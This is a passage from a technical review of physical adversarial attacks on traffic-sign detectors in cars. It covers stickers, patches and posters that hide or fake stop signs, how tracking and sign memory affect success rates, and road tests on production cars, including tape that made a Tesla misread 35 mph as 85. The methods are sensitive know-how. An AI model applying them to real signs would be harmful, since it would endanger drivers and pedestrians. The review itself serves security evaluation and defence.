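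They photographed the signs indoors from the same 15 positions that Eykholt's group had used for the classifiers. The detector labelled the strong "person" sign as a person from 13 positions (87%) and the "sports ball" sign as a sports ball from six (40%). It reported each as a stop sign from only one position, 60 degrees to the side. The fainter "person" sign worked from just two positions, which shows how much the attack depended on a conspicuous pattern.

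For the road test, the team put each strong sign next to a real one in a car park and drove toward the pair from about 200 feet at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. It labeled an altered sign as a stop sign in one of 1,217 frames. It usually didn't detect the altered sign, and it gave the attackers' chosen label in 47% of frames for "person" and 36% for "sports ball".

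This is the strongest early evidence that a detector can miss an altered sign during most of an approach, because the team tested the real sign at the same time and in the same light. However, they tested each pattern in only one drive. The indoor results also suggest that conditions matter. Indoors, from 25 feet straight ahead, Faster R-CNN recognised the third sign as a stop sign with 91% confidence, but it never did so in the car park.

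The patterns transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs through seven others trained on COCO, and six found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the third pattern. The "person" sign transferred better, fooling three of the seven in at least 11 photographs, but three others still found a stop sign in 13 or more. Several of the resistant models were versions of Faster R-CNN with different internal layers, so an attacker needs to know more about a car's detector than its family.

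### Longer distances and wider angles

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tried to extend the range of these attacks, working mostly with YOLO v3. Their hiding attack lowered the sign's score in the final output and also changed the values in earlier layers, so that less information about the sign reached the end of the network.

They had noticed that a detector tends to recognise even an altered stop sign if there is a pole underneath and a street behind it. They therefore collected street scenes from an image search and placed the sign where a real one would stand, instead of pasting it onto random backgrounds. They also limited the pattern to dull colours, which printers reproduce more accurately. The stickers covered 20% to 25% of the sign, so an effective pattern does not have to cover nearly the whole sign, as ShapeShifter's did.

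For the appearing attack, the researchers used what they call a nested pattern on a 60-centimetre poster. YOLO v3 detects objects at three scales, and the part that detects small objects is the easiest to fool because it relies on few pixels. The whole poster is small enough for this part when seen from far away, but only the centre is small enough when seen close up. They therefore computed the centre for short distances and the full poster for long ones.

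Zhao and colleagues filmed both attacks with phones at four angles between 0 and 60 degrees, on a sunny and a cloudy day. Averaged over the angles, the hiding attack worked in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and in 70% at 10 to 15 metres. They attribute the lower rate at close range to the detector performing better on larger images of the sign. The appearing attack, by contrast, succeeded on the cloudy day in more than 98% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, at every angle, and weakened with distance and at wide angles.

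Across distances from 5 to 25 metres, the hiding attack averaged 83% at 60 degrees but only 60% head-on. The head-on figure matters more on a road. If a sign stands three metres to the side of the camera's path and faces along the road, the camera views it at about 9 degrees from 20 metres. The angle reaches 60 degrees only when the car is less than two metres short of the sign.

Zhao and colleagues also report success rates of up to 90% indoors and 72% outdoors on three detectors they had not used to compute the patterns. These are best-case figures, but they are better than ShapeShifter's transfer results. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of distances is less fair, because they give ShapeShifter's range as 12 metres, which was the limit of its indoor photographs, although its road test started at about 60 metres.

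These attacks and the detectors they targeted are now several years old. Researchers have since tried similar attacks on production cars, re-evaluated them for systems that remember signs, and used them to test new defences. In one such test, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, pasted patterns onto 256 photographs of stop signs and ran a small, recent version of YOLO on them. RP2 made the detector miss, mislabel or badly misplace the sign in 70% of the photographs. FTE, an attack that Jia and colleagues published in 2022, did so in 85%. Digital tests like this leave out printing and the camera, which makes the attacks easier, but the results show that newer detectors can still be fooled.

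### Patches for detectors the attacker has never seen

An attacker who does not know which detector a car uses can compute a pattern using several at once. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a square patch using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, then tested it on a third detector, SSD. They pasted the patch onto the objects in COCO photographs and measured mean average precision over all kinds of object.

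With a plain grey patch, SSD scored 56.9. The new patch reduced the score to 32.1, while the best older patch, computed on a single version of YOLO, reduced it to 37.5. Using two detectors helped, but a patch computed on one already produced most of the drop. Adjusting each detector's weight during the search, which the researchers emphasise, made almost no difference, as SSD scored 32.2 without it.

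These scores do not measure how often a detector would miss a stop sign. Zhu and colleagues printed their patches and describe high success rates in real scenes, but they show only pictures of those tests and don't give the rates.

How well a pattern transfers from one detector to another may depend mainly on the layers that turn the picture into a feature map. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) tested this in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, using faint digital patterns over whole street scenes. They computed the patterns on a Faster R-CNN model, whose score fell from 30.2 to 0.2. The score of RetinaNet, which has a different design but used the same kind of feature layers, fell from 28.7 to 2.2. The score of another Faster R-CNN model, with a different kind of feature layers, fell only from 31.8 to 17.0. If visible stickers behave the same way, knowing a car's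 feature layers would help an attacker more than knowing the type of detector built on them.

### Attacks that work for part of the approach

The same Qualcomm researchers printed a ShapeShifter sign and drove a car with a front camera toward it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 metres and at 20 metres, the only distances they report results for. A second model in the car, a segmentation model that marks the outline of each object, still found the stop sign at both distances. The attacker had not computed the pattern to fool this second model.

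The defence compares the two models' outputs and raises an alarm when they disagree. In this test, it only recorded the alarm and did not affect the driving. An attacker can try to fool both models in the same way at once. This made the attack harder to detect in digital tests, but the comparison still detected most of it.

Wu and colleagues attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove toward it from 20 metres. The patch came from SysAdv, an earlier attack meant to hide signs from the detector. SysAdv's designers had used recordings of real driving to choose the sign sizes for their patch search. The table shows how often the patch worked on an undefended YOLO model.

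| Distance from the sign | Frames in which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | none |
| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

Beyond 12 metres, the camera could not record enough of the pattern for the attack to work. In the last few metres, the patch lost much of its effect because the search had included few such close views. A single average for the approach would not show these changes. The car had several metres in which to detect the sign before the attack began to work, but whether that helps depends on what the system does when it detects a sign and then loses it.

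In a separate vehicle-security challenge, a car with a wide-angle camera drove at 20 km/h, and two versions of the patch worked in 76% and 72% of frames. These rates are consistent with totals of only 29 and 32 frames, or about three seconds of driving for each version.

The distance at which the attack worked differed between road tests. Zhao's stickers worked best at 20 to 25 metres, whereas the SysAdv patch had no effect until the car was within 12 metres of the sign. The tests used different cameras, detectors and patterns, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. An attacker therefore cannot expect a distance from one experiment to hold for another car.

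Wu and colleagues built a defence that exploits how poorly attacks transfer from one detector to another. Their software generates a new set of slightly different detectors for each frame and gives each one a differently scrambled version of the picture, so an attacker cannot compute a pattern for those detectors in advance. With this protection running all the time, the patch on the private road worked in 2.5% of frames on average. Another version uses less computation because it starts the extra detectors only when a sign disappears abruptly for three frames. With that version, the rate was 5.8%. The highest rate for an attacker who knew everything about the defence except its random numbers was 26%, in a digital test.

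### What carries over from a classifier

Experiments since December 2017 show that altered signs can fool detectors. They do not overturn the October finding by Lu and colleagues that two detectors recognised signs with the classifier stickers about as well as real stop signs. Eykholt's group used the same basic method before and after that test, and it fooled a detector once the researchers had rewritten the objective to suit the detector's boxes and varied the sign's position in the frame during the search. A high success rate on a classifier is therefore no evidence that the same stickers will hide the sign from a detector.

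None of these attacks made a detector label a stop sign as a speed limit, and the detectors in the 2017 and 2018 studies again had no such label. In a system with a separate detector and classifier, a pattern that hides the sign from the detector would prevent that error, because the classifier never receives a sign that the detector misses.

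## From single video frames to a remembered sign

Most published success rates for altered signs give the share of video frames in which the attack worked. A car driving past a sign captures a hundred or more frames of it and must combine them into one result, such as an icon on the display. An attack that works in half the frames might therefore succeed every time or never, depending on how the software combines them. The attacker's goal also matters, because a rule that makes it hard to hide a real sign can make it easier to insert a fake one.

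### Majority votes

In a majority vote, the software collects the outputs from several frames and reports the one that more than half of them share. Eykholt and colleagues assumed such a vote when they argued that their stickers would fool a car, and Lu and colleagues assumed one when they argued that a car would still register the sign. If an attack works in each of n frames with probability x, and the frames are independent, it wins the vote with probability

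P(win) = Σ C(n, k) · xᵏ · (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of n. The 2017 drive-by test would have yielded about 25 sampled frames per approach. With 25 frames, an attack that works in 60% of them wins 85% of votes, and one that works in 40% wins only 15%. The art stickers' rate of about 85% would win practically every time. Hiding and appearing attacks face the same hurdle here, since each needs more than half of the frames.

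A vote over all the frames of a car's approach would work badly, because even a clean sign is too small to detect in many of the distant frames, and these would count as votes against it. A running vote over the last few frames avoids this, but its result can change as the car gets closer. The SysAdv patch that Wu and colleagues tested never hid the stop sign beyond 12 metres and always hid it between 8 and 4 metres, so a running vote would have reported the sign at 15 metres and dropped it by 5 metres.

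### Short-term tracking

Tracking software links detections of the same object across frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method. The tracker stores each object's position and velocity and predicts where the object will be in the next frame. If the detector reports a box that overlaps the prediction enough, the tracker assigns the box to that object and corrects the stored values.

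The tracker starts a track only after H detections in a row, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes the track after R frames without a matching box, so a short gap doesn't end it. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of H = 6 and R = 60 for video at 30 frames a second. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced SysAdv, lists smaller values for two open-source driving systems: H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu's Apollo, and H = 3 and R = 5 for Autoware.

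To erase a sign that the car is already tracking, an attack has to hide it for R frames in a row. At 30 mph and 30 frames a second, the car covers 27 metres in 60 frames but less than three metres in six. An attack therefore has to work for most of the approach if R is 60, but only for a moment if R is six.

Jia and colleagues calculate that an attack needs a success rate above 98% to defeat a tracker with R = 60, because hiding the sign in 59 of 60 frames is not enough. If frames were independent, an attack that works in 59 of 60 frames on average would succeed in 60 consecutive frames only 36% of the time, and a 95% chance would require a rate of about 99.9%. Jia and colleagues also write that no existing attack had come close to 98%. However, in the car-park drives by Chen and colleagues, Faster R-CNN had labelled the altered signs as stop signs in only one of 1,217 frames, so those signs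 would probably have defeated this tracker.

An attack can also keep the tracker from starting a track. Suppose it hides the sign in half of 100 frames, chosen at random. The detector still has a 55% chance of finding the sign in six consecutive frames, and is almost certain to find it in three. An appearing attack that works in half of the frames has the same chances of starting a track for a fake sign, and that track then survives for up to R frames without another detection. R is larger than H in all these settings, so tracking favours the appearing attack.

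Jia and colleagues also found a way to exploit the tracker. Their pattern suppresses the correct box and makes the detector report another slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the same object. The tracker then calculates a false sideways velocity and predicts the object's next position incorrectly. When the attack stops, the real object no longer matches its old track and needs H frames to get a new one. In 20 driving clips, attacking three frames was enough nearly every time, whereas erasing the box for three frames worked in at most 25% of cases. The targets were vehicles in digitally altered video. With H = 6, the real object is missing for only a fifth of a second, which matters more for a car just ahead than for a stop sign.

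### Signs that stay in memory

Trackers of this kind typically discard an object within three seconds, but Wang and colleagues found that some production cars keep signs in memory for far longer. They parked each of four cars, labelled C1 to C4, and displayed a sign at the roadside ahead for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past the empty spot.

The cars display a new speed limit only as they pass the sign, so a limit that appeared at the empty spot had to come from memory. For stop signs, the researchers checked whether the icon stayed on until the car had passed the spot and then went out. They tested every combination of display time and waiting time three times, and each combination gave the same result all three times.

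| Car | Remembered the stop sign | Remembered the speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Never | Does not show speed limits |
| C2 | Always | Always |
| C3 | Does not show stop signs | Always |
| C4 | Does not show stop signs | Always |

The displays changed at the place where the sign had stood, so these cars had stored the sign's position as well as its type. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The cars could not have taken the positions from a map, because the researchers had put the signs up temporarily on the roof of a parking structure. Storing the position makes sense in ordinary driving, since a sign leaves the camera's view just before the car reaches it.

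The "three of four cars" result is weaker evidence for stop signs, because only two of the cars display stop signs and only one of those remembered them. The cars also stood still during the wait, so the test cannot rule out a memory that expires after several minutes or a timer that pauses when the car stops. This hardly matters on the road, because a car usually reaches a sign within seconds of detecting it.

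The discovery has changed how researchers run such tests, because a sign remembered from one run could affect the result of the next. For *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) drove each car away from the test site after every run and made sure its memory was clear before the next one.

### From memory segments to a success rate

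A car with spatial memorization needs to recognise a real sign only once. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car could memorise the sign, while an appearing attack has to work at just one. Wang and colleagues expressed these requirements as two formulas.

Let t be the time for which the system has to detect a sign before it memorises it. Divide the approach into m segments, each as long as the distance the car travels in that time, and suppose the attack succeeds in each segment with probability x. If the segments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them is

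P(hidden) = xᵐ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, which has probability (1 − x)ᵐ, so

P(appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

Wang and colleagues consider two to five segments realistic because a sign is normally in view for at least two to five seconds and the cars stored it in memory within one second.

| Success in each segment | Hiding, 2 segments | Appearing, 2 segments | Hiding, 5 segments | Appearing, 5 segments |
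|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 3% | 97% |
| 70% | 49% | 91% | 17% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 59% | over 99.9% |

With five segments, an attacker needs an 87% success rate in each segment to hide the sign on half of all drives, but only 13% to make a fake sign appear that often. Restoring detection in one segment is enough to defeat a hiding attack, whereas a defence against fake signs has to work in all five.

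An attack's success rate usually varies with distance, which an average over frames doesn't show. Suppose an attack never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half. Its average success rate is 50%, whether the attack hides a real sign or makes a fake one appear. But the hiding attack always fails, because the car has already memorised the sign in the far half, while the appearing attack always succeeds, because the car memorises the fake sign in the near half.

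The general formulas allow for such differences. Let d be the distance from which the system can detect an unaltered sign, and v the car's speed. Each memory segment is v·t long, so m = d/(v·t). Researchers usually measure success over n distance ranges of equal length, which need not match the memory segments. Each range then contains m/n segments, and Wang and colleagues give all of them the success rate measured in that range, fᵢ:

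P(hidden) = Π fᵢ^(d/(n·v·t))

P(appears) = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(n·v·t))

The symbol Π means that the n terms are multiplied together. If a memory segment covers several ranges, its rate is the average of the rates in those ranges.

Suppose an attack hides a sign 90% of the time at every distance up to 30 metres, and a car needs half a second to memorise the sign. At 30 mph, each segment is 6.7 metres long and the approach contains about 4.5 of them, so the attack succeeds 62% of the time. At 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof where Wang and colleagues tested their cars, there are about 27 segments and the attack succeeds 6% of the time. If the formula is right, slow tests make hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in normal traffic.

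The memorization time has just as much influence, and nobody outside the manufacturers seems to know it. The show-and-hide experiment showed only that it is one second or less, because the researchers tried no shorter display. Experiments with briefly projected signs suggest it could be much shorter. In *MobilBye* (2019), a sign projected for a tenth of a second fooled a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises a Wired article in which the shortest effective times were 0.125 seconds for a Mobileye and 0.42 seconds for a Tesla. These are times to trigger a reaction, and a system might take longer to store a sign. If the memorization time is 0.1 seconds, the 30 mph approach contains 22 segments, and the 90% attack hides the sign on only 9% of drives.

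### The hiding attacks, scored again

Wang and colleagues then used the formula to rescore three attacks that earlier work had judged effective: RP2, the stickers from *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB), and FTE. They printed stop signs carrying each attack, computed with full access to one version of YOLO, and measured outdoors how often that detector missed the sign in each 5-metre range. They also ran six other detectors on the signs to see how well the attacks transferred. The last column averages the results for all three attacks across those six detectors.

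| Distance from the sign | RP2 on YOLO v2 | SIB on YOLO v3 | FTE on YOLO v5 | Transfer, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% | 28.8% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% | 31.6% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% | 32.0% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% | 40.9% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% | 53.9% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% | 47.1% |
| Average over ranges | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
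| Score with memory | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% | 12.6% |

Each attack has a weak range in which the car can memorise the sign. RP2 works badly between 5 and 15 metres. FTE is strong close up but rarely hides the sign between 15 and 20 metres. SIB's success rate never falls below 56.6% in any range, so it keeps about half of its original rate. The transferred attacks have no range as weak as FTE's worst, but their success rates are mediocre in all six ranges, and multiplying them together gives a low score.

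The scores are averages over 60 combinations of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph) and 20 memorization times from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 mph, the general formula gives SIB a score of about 3% for a memorization time of 0.1 seconds, 50% for 0.5 seconds and 70% for 1 second. SIB's published score of 45.1% therefore depends as much on which memorization times were averaged as on the stickers.

In the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, which gives the same RP2 figures, YOLO v2 found an unaltered stop sign in every frame within 10 metres, in 71.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, in 31.3% between 15 and 20 metres, and in none beyond 20 metres. Its failure to find even the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres is a simpler explanation for RP2's near-perfect rates at that distance than the attack. From 10 to 20 metres, YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

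A plain stop sign would therefore score about 50% as a "hiding attack" on the usual average, against 56.8% for RP2. The new formula is much less affected by the detector's own failures. A range in which the detector misses every sign does not change the product. The clean sign scores zero because the detector always finds it close up. Some of RP2's remaining 6.6% comes from YOLO v2's poor detection between 10 and 20 metres.

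### Fake signs and misread signs

Accounting for memory reverses which of the two attacks in *Seeing isn't Believing* succeeds more often. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the hiding attack worked in 87.1% of frames and the appearing attack in 29.1%. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, the hiding attack's success rate fell to 45.1% and the appearing attack's rose to 87.6%. On the six other detectors, the hiding attack's rate fell from 38.9% to 12.4%, while the appearing attack's rose from 31.7% to 64.2%.

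Some refinements to an attack also add little once the system remembers signs. Zhao and colleagues designed a nested pattern to make a fake sign work both close up and far away. When Wang and colleagues added such a pattern to an RP2 appearing attack, its average success rate over the distance ranges rose from 67.6% to 82.8%. The success rate with memory rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler poster already worked nearly every time in at least one range.

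Ma and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a fake stop sign that their detector recognised in 47.8% of frames at night. They write that memory could raise the recognition rate of the whole system to 100%. This is plausible, but their tests on production cars took place on a sunny afternoon and did not include the fake stop sign.

The 2017 stickers were a misclassification attack. Wang and colleagues point out that the result of such an attack depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the car's memory. If it doesn't, the car keeps its first reading, which comes from the farthest segment in which the system recognises a sign. If it does, the reading from the nearest segment determines the result for speed-limit signs. For stop signs, the driver might see the correct and false signs in turn or both at once, and it is unclear whether that counts as a successful attack.

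Whether a car keeps its first or last reading of a sign would affect how well the sticker attack works. In the lab, the stickers clearly fooled LISA-CNN from 15 feet and beyond, but in several close views from the side they fooled it only narrowly or not at all. The attack would therefore be more likely to succeed against a car that keeps its first reading than one that keeps its last, provided that the car's detector found the sign from far enough away. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the production cars follow.

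### When segments fail together

The product xᵐ is valid only if success in each segment is independent of success in the others. Neighbouring segments share the same print, light, camera and detector, so independence is unlikely. If the afternoon sun washes out a sticker at 20 metres, it will probably do the same at 15.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that with probability c the whole approach has a single outcome, so that the attack works in every segment or in none, and that otherwise the segments are independent. Then

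P(hidden) = c·x + (1 − c)·xᵐ

P(appears) = c·x + (1 − c)·[1 − (1 − x)ᵐ]

In this model, c is also the correlation between any two segments. The table gives the results for five segments.

| Correlation c | Hiding, x = 50% | Appearing, x = 50% | Hiding, x = 90% | Appearing, x = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 75% | 95% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |

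Correlation between segments makes an attack more likely to hide a sign and less likely to make one appear. With a correlation of 0.5, an attack that works half the time in each segment hides the sign on about one drive in four instead of one in 32. Hiding remains the harder goal unless the correlation is perfect, but the gap is much smaller than it would be if the segments were independent.

Even if success in one segment is correlated with success in another, a hiding attack can't succeed more often than it does in its weakest segment. If each 5-metre range is a separate segment, that caps SIB at 56.6%, RP2 at 10% and FTE at 3.1%. FTE's published score of 5.2% is above its cap, presumably because long memory segments average the weak range with better ones on either side. The conclusion about RP2 and FTE therefore doesn't depend on assuming that segments are independent. SIB's true success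 rate could be somewhat higher than 45.1%, even if the assumed memorization times are right.

The transfer results show some sign of correlation. Putting the six averaged rates from the table's last column into the formula gives only 3% to 4%, but the published score is 12.6%. Wang and colleagues averaged the results of the six detectors, so the attacks probably fooled some detectors fairly consistently and others hardly at all. The split was even sharper on real cars, where each attack on a given car and sign type either worked on all three runs past the altered sign or failed on all three. If every run had a 12.6% chance of success, about a third of the 30 combinations should have produced mixed results. The 12.6% is therefore better read as a rough share of systems that an attack can fool than as the risk on each drive.

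The 2023 paper makes a similar assumption about single frames, treating each miss as independent of the others. To simulate an attack that hides a sign in 60% of frames at some distance, Wang and colleagues deleted each detection with a probability of 60%. The chance of six misses in a row, enough to erase a track with Apollo's settings, is then about 5%. Real misses probably come in blocks, as the car passes through a stretch of road where the pattern works, so long gaps would be more common than in the simulation.

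The formulas also use the share of successful frames in a segment as the chance that the attack succeeds in that segment, but the two can differ widely. At 20 frames a second, a half-second segment has ten frames. Suppose the attack has an independent 60% chance of hiding the sign in each frame. If the car memorises a sign after three detections, the attack succeeds only 17% of the time. If the car requires six, the attack succeeds 83% of the time. The formulas would use 60% in both cases. Manufacturers have not published their rules for memorising signs.

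Spatial memorization may partly explain why hiding attacks rarely succeed on production cars, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but it cannot be the only reason. C1 did not remember stop signs, yet all six attacks they tried on it failed. Their attacks fooled only C2, which had remembered the stop sign in every test. The attacks on C1 more likely failed because patterns computed on public detectors did not transfer to the car's own detector.

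## What happened when attacks were tried on production cars

C1's resistance contrasts with the results of earlier vehicle tests. Between 2019 and 2022, three teams reported that altered signs had fooled production cars. Each team tested only one or two models, and two of the teams did not name the models they tested.

### Three early successes

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman International tried to make a car read one speed limit as another. They chose speed-limit signs because most commercial systems of the time recognised only those. They had no access to the car's software, so they computed the adversarial patterns on their own classifiers, and at first expected fewer than 5% to work on the car.

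To avoid printing hundreds of signs that would fail, the team showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away. They ran the photographs through a second classifier, which they had not used to compute the patterns. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views from which it classified the unaltered sign correctly. The team picked the most promising of these by hand, printed them at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert, along with some unaltered signs.

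The team drove the car around the track for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the recognition system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs did so on almost every lap. However, the team had printed only signs that passed a strict selection. Even if they had printed 50, the 20 that worked would be little more than 1% of the original 1,500, though some of the discarded signs might have worked too.

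Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car reported the speed limit they had chosen, or if the recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected. They counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign, because that is a reasonable response to an altered sign. In a test of hiding attacks, the same reaction would count as a success, so the 40% can't be compared directly with results from such tests.

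*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers first put computer-designed stickers on a 35 mph sign, and the camera soon read it as 85 mph. They then simplified the change until a single piece of tape across the middle of the "3" caused the same misreading. Fortune (2020) reports that the car accelerated by itself under cruise control and the researcher at the wheel slowed it safely.

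The test shows that a production system can fail on a simpler alteration than the ones researchers compute in a laboratory, since placing one strip of tape doesn't require a neural network. Lengthening the middle bar of a 3 also makes it look slightly more like an 8 to a person, although MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* describes the change as one that a passing driver would almost never notice.

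Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) introduced the FTE attack in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* and tried two versions of it on a new 2021 car. One was meant to hide a sign and the other to make the car read it as any other sign, and both worked. The team had computed the patterns on YOLO v5, adding blur and changes of resolution to the simulated views to imitate a camera in a moving car. They tested the patterns on public detectors with more than 1,000 video clips, but the evidence from the car is thin because they tried each attack on it only once, as they later confirmed to Wang and colleagues.

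A team that tests its signs on only one car and fails to fool it has little to publish. Published tests of this kind can therefore prove that an attack is possible, but they are little evidence of how often it would work on other cars.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

To measure this, Wang and colleagues chose RP2, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks that had already worked on detectors other than the ones used to compute them. For RP2, they used the 2018 stickers designed for detectors rather than the 2017 stickers for classifiers. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign, which made 12 altered signs.

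The researchers borrowed or rented four cars, labeled C1 to C4. They listed five models, one of which they did not test, so that readers could not identify the cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. C2 displays both kinds of sign and the others display only one, which made five sign-reading functions to test. The researchers tried six attacks on each, for a total of 30 combinations.

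The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The researchers used a light meter to keep lighting conditions similar and started each run about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect an unaltered one. They drove at 5 mph and repeated every combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit as it passed. With unaltered signs, every car displayed the right sign in every run.

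The table shows the number of successful runs for each attack. The third column gives the transfer rates that Wang and colleagues took from the original papers.

| Attack | Surrogate | Transfer rate in original paper | C1, stop sign | C2, stop sign | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
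| SIB | YOLO v5 | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 6.67% is a share of complete drives past a sign, while the original rates are shares of video frames. The lower figure is more relevant to a driver, who sees only what the car finally displays.

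Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the sales of all five brands on their list, including one they did not test. Without that brand, the share falls to between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Both estimates assume that all models of a brand use the same system.

### The stop-sign function that failed

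Both successful attacks were against C2's stop-sign function, and both worked in all three runs. The average over 30 combinations matters little to an owner of that car, because it reliably failed to display two of the six altered stop signs, and an attacker needs only one that works. The attacks fooled one of the four car models, or one of the two that display stop signs at all.

RP2 had the lowest transfer rate of the three attacks in laboratory tests, yet it worked on C2, while FTE had the highest and worked on none of the cars. Transfer rates on public detectors can therefore understate or overstate the risk for a particular product.

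However, the RP2 figure doesn't predict how the pattern that worked on C2 would perform. Eykholt and colleagues computed their stickers on YOLO v2 and measured the 18.9% on Faster R-CNN, whereas Wang and colleagues computed theirs on Faster R-CNN and tried them on C2. That version of RP2 worked on the car, but a version computed on YOLO v5 failed. For SIB, the YOLO version worked and the Faster R-CNN version failed. An attacker could not have concluded from these results that C2's detector resembles one surrogate more than the other.

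Wang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why some commercial systems are easier to fool than academic models. A manufacturer may try to avoid false alarms by having the detector report a stop sign only when its confidence is very high, in which case a hiding attack needs to lower the score only a little. Carmakers also take a long time to bring new detection models into production, so a new car may contain an old detector. C2's speed-limit function resisted all six attacks, which might mean that its maker tuned it differently from the stop-sign function.

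The two successes show that C2's stop-sign function is vulnerable to two particular patterns. They are weaker evidence that it is more vulnerable in general than the other four functions, because two successes placed at random among the 30 combinations would share the same car and sign about 17% of the time.

### How much memory can explain

Spatial memorization cannot explain why the attacks failed on C1, because C1 doesn't have it. But the patterns may still have affected C1's detector. If C1 had shown the icon briefly at 20 metres and then lost it, the attack would presumably still have counted as a failure, much as it would on a car with spatial memorization.

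C2's failures are even harder to reconcile with memory as a strong defence. Suppose that C2 can detect a stop sign from 30 metres and needs a full second to memorise it, the longest time compatible with the earlier memory tests. At 5 mph, the approach lasts more than 13 seconds, which gives the car about 13 chances to memorise the sign. If those chances were independent, an attack would need a success rate of about 98% on each one to have a 50% probability of hiding the sign in three runs out of three. On six public detectors, the team's RP2 and SIB signs succeeded in an average of only 43% and 39% of frames. The two patterns that worked on C2 must have affected its detector far more consistently than those models.

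Memory may still have contributed to the other failures, since 22 of the 28 failed combinations were on functions that remember signs. An attack might have hidden the sign for most of a drive and failed because the car detected it once, or it might have had no effect. The display looks the same in both cases.

The team's show-and-hide method could separate the two explanations. A researcher could park the car 25 metres from an altered sign, uncover the sign for one second, cover it again and drive past. If the car displayed the sign, its detector must have recognised it from that distance. Repeating this every five metres would show where along the approach each attack failed. If an attack worked from most distances but failed on a complete drive, memory would be a good explanation. If it failed from every distance, the pattern would not have transferred.

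Wang and colleagues also point out that their formula gives transferred hiding attacks a success rate of 12.6% on public detectors, not far from the 6.67% on cars, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 12.6% is for stop signs at 25 to 35 mph, whereas the cars were moving at 5 mph, where the formula gives a much lower rate. Most of the car tests also involved speed-limit signs. On stop signs alone, two of 12 combinations worked (16.7%), more than the formula predicts even at the higher speeds.

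Maps cannot explain the failures either, since no map could have listed the temporary signs on the roof.

### Copied attacks and three runs

The researchers behind the three attacks had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original authors. Wang's team tested the copies on the same surrogates and over the same distances as the papers. The rebuilt RP2 hid the sign in 60.5% of cases, compared with 63.5% for the original, and the rebuilt FTE in 98.7%, compared with 98.8%. The rebuilt SIB was stronger than the original, hiding the sign in 84.5% of cases compared with 60.5%.

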